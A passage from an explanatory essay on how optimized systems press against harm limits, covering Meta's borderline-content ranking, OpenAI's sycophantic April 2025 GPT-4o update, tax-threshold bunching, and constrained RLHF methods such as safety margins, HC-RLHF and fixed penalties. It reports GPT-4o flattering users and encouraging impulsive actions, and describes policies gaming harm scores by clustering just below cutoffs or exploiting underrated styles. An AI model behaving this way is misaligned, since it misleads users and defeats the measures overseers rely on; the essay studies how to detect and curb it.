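An average across all viewers can also hide what a personalized system shows to some of them. YouTube's surveys found that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers, but a ranking system can learn who they are. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* reports that during the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies. The researchers also looked at how often these teenagers saw posts that Instagram permits but that experts consider potentially harmful, such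 as those prominently displaying body parts. According to tech360.tv's *Internal Meta Research Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content*, such posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 most affected teenagers saw and 3.3% of what the others saw. The average for the whole group was about 4.7%. The survey doesn't show whether the posts made teenagers unhappy with their bodies, since teenagers who are already unhappy may seek out these posts.

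In October 2023, Meta replaced its guideline of demoting borderline posts for everyone with "personalized ranking", according to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025). Under the current policy, described in Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), Facebook makes borderline content less visible to people who prefer not to see it. A creator can therefore still gain from approaching the line if enough of the audience doesn't object. The gain also depends on how Facebook identifies people's preferences, because Zuckerberg's note described people engaging with posts they disliked.

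A former Meta engineer told the BBC that his team had worked on reducing borderline content until a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting it, because Meta was losing to TikTok and its share price was down. Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims.

In January 2025 Zuckerberg also loosened enforcement of Meta's rules. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* that Meta would require higher confidence before removing posts and would use automatic filters only for illegal content and severe violations. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch fewer bad posts as a result. Violent and graphic content on Facebook then rose from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. These figures cover only content that breaks the rules, so they don't show what happened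 to borderline posts.

*The performance of borderline content on Facebook* (Rogers and Koronska, 2026), a study by outside researchers, found that borderline sources received only about 330,000 of roughly 47 million engagements with US election stories in 2024, or 0.7%. This was far less than in 2016 or 2020. But the study classified whole websites rather than single posts, and we can't tell from the small total how well each borderline post did. Engagement could have been low because such content had already been demoted, because there was less of it, or because users weren't interested.

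For ads, Meta still uses a graded penalty. The documents Horwitz described show that it bans an advertiser only when its systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charges likely scammers below that threshold more to win an ad auction. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The documents also describe a limit on enforcement in early 2025, when the team vetting advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. The spokesman said that this number came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

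### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public case involving a chatbot is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.

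Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

User approval also influenced the choice among finished versions. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. They then tried these on some users, who preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return the next day after using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the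 team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users liked it.

OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy, but none of its release tests measured it, so this case doesn't show optimization pushing a sycophancy score toward a limit. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. The candidates that reached the user trial had the best safety scores, which is nearly the opposite of barely passing.

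The selection resembles the earlier example of 20 variants, in which the developer picks the most engaging one that passes. If flattery raises approval and no test detects it, that procedure will tend to pick a flattering variant. But we can't tell from one release how often this happens. Training had also changed the balance among several rewards, so part of the failure looks like the result of a penalty that had become too weak.

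OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and deciding that problems with a model's personality could block a release. A sycophancy test with a passing score creates a limit that a later model could approach.

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew the update. When the company announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). Only about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. The protesters' attachment suggests that users' approval is a poor way to detect this kind of harm, though it doesn't prove that the model harmed them.

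Meta's social chatbots also passed their release checks, but the published results don't show how close any version came to failing.

### Taxpayers below a threshold

Economists detect people gathering just inside a rule by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of cases on the favorable side of a threshold. If many more people report an income just below a tax threshold than we would expect from the rest of the distribution, some of them have probably adjusted their income or what they report.

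Suppose, with invented numbers, that people pay 5% of their whole income in tax if they earn up to 300,000 rupees and 7.5% if they earn more. Economists call this kind of jump in the tax bill a notch. Someone who earns 300,000 rupees keeps 285,000, but someone who earns 301,000 keeps only 278,425. It takes an income of about 308,100 to get back to 285,000, so a person who could choose any income would never pick one between 300,000 and 308,100.

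Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied notches in Pakistan's income tax. Tax records let them compare the excess of people below each notch with the shortage above it. An earlier version, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, reports large and sharp bunching.

People who remain in the range where earning less would leave them with more money probably couldn't adjust their income or hadn't noticed the notch. Their number shows how much these obstacles, which economists call frictions, reduce the response. If 40% of the expected number remain in that range, only about 60% of people were able to respond, so bunching would be about 1.7 times as large without frictions. Bunching can therefore be small even when the incentive is strong.

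Pakistan's company tax makes it possible to estimate how much of this adjustment is false reporting. Firms pay tax on profit, but when their profit is low compared with their turnover, they pay tax on turnover instead. Hiding profit saves tax only until the turnover tax applies, so a dishonest firm has no reason to hide more. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* finds that many firms report profits close to this point. They would gain little by changing their actual business to get there, so the bunching mostly reflects evasion. The estimates suggest that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

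These firms bunch in the profit they report, which can differ from the profit they make. Similarly, a policy's measured harm could be close to the limit when its true harm is not.

### Testing harm scores for bunching

A developer could run the same test on a chatbot whose filter blocks every reply with a harm score above 0.50. The developer records the scores before the filter acts, counts the replies in each narrow band of scores, and fits a smooth curve to the bands far from the cutoff. The curve predicts how many replies would score near the cutoff if the cutoff had no influence. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

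| Harm score | Replies predicted by the curve | Actual replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44–0.46 | 280 | 283 |
| 0.46–0.48 | 260 | 330 |
| 0.48–0.50 | 240 | 530 |
| 0.50–0.52 | 220 | 90 |
| 0.52–0.54 | 200 | 85 |

The two bands just below the cutoff contain 360 more replies than predicted. Chance would rarely move the predicted count of 240 by more than about 45, so the 530 replies in the last permitted band are a clear excess. The two bands above the cutoff still contain about 42% of the replies predicted there, which suggests that the policy controls its score imperfectly.

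It matters that the developer records the scores before filtering, because a filter that deletes replies always leaves a gap above the cutoff, even if the policy has learned nothing. Deleting replies doesn't add any just below the cutoff, though. If the system replaces each blocked reply with a new one, the replacements should spread over all permitted scores instead of piling up at 0.49.

Most taxpayers who bunch at a notch would have reported higher incomes without it. A policy trained for engagement can also reach the harm cutoff from below, by making harmless replies more provocative. Comparing its harm scores with those of the same model before training would help to show whether replies moved up or down to the cutoff.

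Scores may also cluster at certain values regardless of the cutoff, just as people tend to report round numbers. Retraining the model with a cutoff of 0.40 would help check this. The excess should move to just below 0.40 if the cutoff caused the bunching. If it stays at 0.49, the cutoff probably isn't the cause. Zuckerberg's statement that the pattern appears wherever Facebook draws the line is the same kind of evidence, but without published numbers.

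Bunching shows that a policy responds to the cutoff, but not that its replies are harmful. To test for harm, people who don't know the scores could rate how harmful replies scored between 0.48 and 0.50 are, using replies from the model before and after training. If the trained model's replies are more harmful at the same score, training has probably selected for harm that the score understates. This test wouldn't work for the first GPT-4o failure without a separate search for new kinds of harm, because nobody had asked raters to look for sycophancy.

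A limit on average harm requires a different test, because it doesn't make individual replies cluster at any particular score. The developer would have to train many models under different limits and check whether each model's average score ends up just below its limit. If all the models end up at about the same score regardless of their limits, the limits aren't determining where training stops.

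## Safety margins and other changes to the limit

A developer who suspects that a harm measure misses some harm can make the limit stricter. In the four-style example, the assistant averages 0.10 on the harm measure, but its true harm is 0.30 because the measure underestimates the harm of the wistful style. To bring true harm down to 0.10, the developer has to cut the limit on measured harm to 0.02. The best policy is then wistful in a third of conversations and plain in the rest, and engagement falls from 4.83 to 2.27.

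An accurate measure would allow an engagement of 2.60 for the same true harm. The margin allows less because it doesn't correct the scores. The wistful style still appears to do the least harm per unit of engagement, so the policy keeps it and drops the warm style, which does a sixth of the harm.

The right margin also depends on the size of the error, which the developer doesn't know. If the wistful style scored 0.15 instead of 0.06, a limit of 0.05 would be strict enough. If all the scores were accurate, a limit of 0.02 would needlessly cut engagement from 2.60 to 1.40. If the wistful style scored zero, no margin would work, because the assistant could be wistful in every conversation and still have a measured harm of zero. A permitted list could still exclude the style.

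### More search needs a larger margin

In the 20-variant example, every variant has a true harm of 0.15 and can pass only through measurement error. Lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 reduces the probability that at least one passes from 97% to 37%. But if the developer tries 200 variants under the new limit, the probability rises to 99%.

The table gives the limits that would keep it at 37%. The last column shows how many safe variants, with a true harm of 0.05, would pass each limit.

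| Variants tried | Limit needed | Safe variants that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.008 | 20% |
| 2,000 | −0.025 | 7% |

The last limit is below zero, so even a harmless variant would meet it only if an error made its estimated harm negative. A margin therefore has to grow with both the size of the error and the amount of search, and a larger margin rejects more of the variants that the developer would want to release.

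When the errors are random, better measurement rejects fewer safe variants than lowering the limit does. Quadrupling the number of conversations per variant also reduces the probability to 37%, but the limit stays at 0.10 and 98% of the safe variants pass. Coverage control instead restricts how selective the search can be.

A stricter cutoff for a filter can be wasteful in the same way. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound on contamination, the harmful share of the answers that a filter accepts:

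> contamination ≤ (error)² / (cutoff² × share of answers accepted)

Here the error is the safety model's root-mean-square error. Suppose it is 0.1, and 40% of answers pass a cutoff of 0.80. The bound on contamination is then 3.9%. If raising the cutoff to 0.95 halves the share that passes, the bound rises to 5.5%, because the stricter cutoff might reject mostly safe answers, though actual contamination may still fall.

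### Limits that must hold with high confidence

A margin can also depend on how much evidence there is. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an algorithm that learns about its environment over many episodes. The algorithm adds a margin to the estimated cost and shrinks it roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The paper proves that, with high probability, the total violation stays below a fixed amount however long learning goes on. Episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in this total, so the guarantee is weaker than a bound on the violations alone.

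If the developer already knows a safe policy, another of their algorithms can avoid all violations with high probability. It follows the safe policy until its estimates are good enough, then considers only policies whose cost is within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. This caution sacrifices some reward. Halving the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit doubles the main term of the bound on that loss. Both proofs assume that errors in the observed costs average zero, so they don't cover systematic errors, such as a style whose cost is always scored too low.

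High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies a similar idea to language models. It splits the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set. During training, the model has to satisfy

> average cost + *K* × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

This resembles the upper confidence bounds on cost in the robot experiments. *K* is larger when samples are small or when the developer demands more confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also scale it up because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, and some look safer than they are by luck.

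Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 10, training uses batches of 64 answers, the safety test uses 4,000, and the developer wants 90% confidence. With the chosen scaling, *K* is about 0.69, so training has to target a cost nearly 7 points below the limit.

The finished model then answers the safety-test prompts, and the method adds about 1.3 standard errors to the average cost. This margin is 0.2 points in the example, but would be 1.3 points with only 100 test answers. The method returns the model if the total is still within the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found." If the average cost is normally distributed and future prompts resemble the test prompts, the probability of returning an unsafe model is at most 10%.

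In 30 training runs with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe one. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every trained model passed the safety test, so the runs don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

HC-RLHF deals with random error and some of the effects of search. But its guarantee covers only one model per test, so a developer who trains 20 unsafe models and tests each at 90% confidence may have up to an 88% chance of passing at least one. Testing each at 99.5% confidence would lower that to 10% but reject more safe models. The method also does nothing about systematic error. Its safety test uses new prompts but the same cost model as training, so the wistful style would pass.

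For a more independent check, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF model's answer less harmful than the Safe RLHF model's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. The gain in helpfulness is surprising, since a stricter limit can't raise the best attainable reward, and adversarial training lowered the robots' reward. The gain probably comes from other differences between the two training runs, so the comparison is poor evidence of how much the margin reduces helpfulness.

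### Limits on the worst cases

A limit on average harm allows a policy to concentrate harm on a few people, such as by being clingy with every lonely user. A developer can instead limit the average harm over the worst share of cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an equivalent for reward, in which training maximizes the average reward over the worst share of a model's answers to each prompt.

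In the three-style example, suppose harm may average at most 0.10 across the worst fifth of conversations. The assistant can be clingy in only 4% of conversations, down from 20%, and is warm in the rest. Engagement falls from 2.60 to 2.12, and average harm falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The policy still ends up at the new limit.

The share of worst cases used to calculate the average has to be as small as the group that needs protection. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. If an assistant's harm scores were 1 for all of these users and 0 for everyone else, the worst fifth of cases would average exactly 0.10 and meet the limit. The worst 2% would average 1 and exceed it.

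Rare harm is hard to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The researchers change the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the original gives a certain answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version gives it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth. The method still requires someone to identify which answers are harmful.

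A limit on the worst share therefore addresses concentrated harm but not systematic error. When the wistful style is available, the best policy under the worst-fifth limit is wistful in about 97% of conversations and clingy in the rest. Its true harm is 0.30 in every conversation.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* aims to make a model at least as safe as the starting model at every percentile of the harm scores, but its training rule is looser. The rule averages the improvements across all percentiles, counting any percentile where the new model is more harmful as zero, and requires the average to reach a set amount. A model could meet a requirement of 10 points by improving the safer half of its distribution by 20 points and leaving the more harmful half unchanged.

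According to the paper, such gaps in the wrong direction typically shrink toward zero by the end of training. The method can also give more weight to the worst percentiles, or count only those. The researchers trained a small language model three times with each of several weightings. The version that counted only the worst percentiles gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, as scored by the cost model used in training. But its average harm score was higher than Safe RLHF's, and it lost some helpfulness.

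GPT-4o-mini then compared answers to HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training. It judged the worst-percentile version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. A version that counted every percentile but weighted the worse ones more heavily was judged less harmful in 30% and more harmful in 21%, and was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. These results are only indirect evidence about extreme harm because they measure how often one answer is less harmful than another, not how harmful the worst answers are.

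### A fixed penalty above the limit

Certifiable Safe RLHF, the fixed-penalty method of Pandit and colleagues, maximizes, for a constant λ,

> reward − λ × max(average harm − limit, 0)

This penalty starts only at the limit, unlike progressive demotion on social networks, which starts before a post breaks the rules. Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and *R*, a penalty weight λ of at least *R*/ε keeps average harm at most ε above the limit, and the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best permitted one. If rewards can be as low as −*R*, λ has to be twice as large.

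In the three-style example, *R* is 5, so using this theorem to guarantee that harm stays within 0.01 of the limit would require a λ of 500. But any λ above 12, the right multiplier, makes the usual mixture of warm and clingy the best policy. With a λ of 10, the best policy is to be clingy every time, which does three times the permitted harm. A developer who isn't sure of the right value therefore has reason to set λ high.

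The fixed penalty is meant to make training more stable. It doesn't address concentrated harm or errors in the harm measure, because the limit still applies to the average score. Pandit and colleagues tried to reduce systematic error separately by training a new cost model on answers that people had labeled safe or unsafe. They then trained four models to separate the effects of the two changes, and people judged the models' answers.

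| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points, changing only the cost model raised it by 11, and changing both raised it by 30. Human judgment is a better check than the cost model's own scores. But the gain may be smaller on other prompts, because these came from the researchers' own collection, which also supplied the new cost model's training data.

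With the penalty λ at 30, every answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. In theory, raising λ further shouldn't matter once the average is within the limit. But if training estimates the average from small batches, one bad batch triggers the penalty even when the overall average is acceptable.

The main version of the method doesn't seem to have made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Pandit and colleagues tested it on XSTest, a set of prompts they hadn't used in training. By human judgment, the model correctly answered 225 of 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words, compared with 221 for Safe RLHF. It correctly refused 191 of 200 harmful prompts, compared with 179 for Safe RLHF.

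### Setting the multiplier after training

LARA, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, calibrates λ on a small set of prompts instead of retraining the model. In its best-of-N form, the system returns the answer with the highest reward minus λ times harm. A developer can change the limit with little computation, but the system has to generate several answers to each prompt.

By design, LARA leaves no slack when the limit binds, so it has no protection against a harm measure that scores some behavior too low. In case users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times, calculating λ for each sample, and using one of the higher values. This adds a margin to the multiplier λ instead of the limit. It should help with random error in λ, but it can't make up for kinds of prompts missing from the calibration set.

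LARA was tested with separate reward and cost models that were not used to choose the answers. On their scores, choosing by reward alone produced very harmful answers, and the calibrated λ of 0.6 gave the best balance among the methods that don't retrain the model. Raising λ to 2 made the answers less helpful and only slightly safer. However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly differed between the three settings.

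Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini is the wrong judge for this comparison. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. This is plausible, but the separate models come from the group behind Safe RLHF, whose data also trained LARA's cost model. The separate models could share some of the cost model's errors and therefore reward the same superficial changes. Human ratings of the same answers would help settle the question.

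### Keeping a second harm measure out of training

A second harm measure can reveal systematic error in the first if their errors differ. Suppose a second measure scores the wistful style 0.20 and agrees with the first on the other styles. After training with the original limit of 0.10, the policy averages 0.10 on the first measure and 0.22 on the second. This gap shows the developer that training has favored something the first measure scores too low.

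The HarmBench classifier had this role in Wachi and colleagues' experiment because the safety filter had accepted every answer the system returned.

The developer will then want to use the second measure in training. If the policy also has to average at most 0.10 on that measure, the best policy is warm in two-thirds of conversations and wistful in the rest. Engagement is 2.93, and true harm falls from 0.30 to 0.13. But neither measure now averages more than 0.10, so the developer no longer has any sign that true harm is still over the limit.

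A held-out measure also loses value if the developer uses it only to decide which models to release, though more slowly than if the developer trained on it. Training gets a score for every answer, while a release test may give only one pass or fail per model. But a developer who keeps revising a model until it passes is still selecting for a model whose harm the measure underestimates.

Training on a measure doesn't always make its false acceptances more common. Pandit and colleagues applied their new cost model to answers from Safe RLHF, and experts judged 9% of the accepted answers to be harmful. For a model trained on the new cost model, the share was 6%. That model was safer overall, which could hide some selection for the cost model's errors, but strong selection would have raised the share.

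A harm measure must affect decisions to protect anyone, but using it that way makes it less independent. Developers can keep it independent for longer by using it only on final candidates and by regularly bringing in new prompts and raters. The raters should not be the people whose judgments trained the first measure, to avoid the shared errors that weakened the audit in Bakshi and Bose's drawer experiment.
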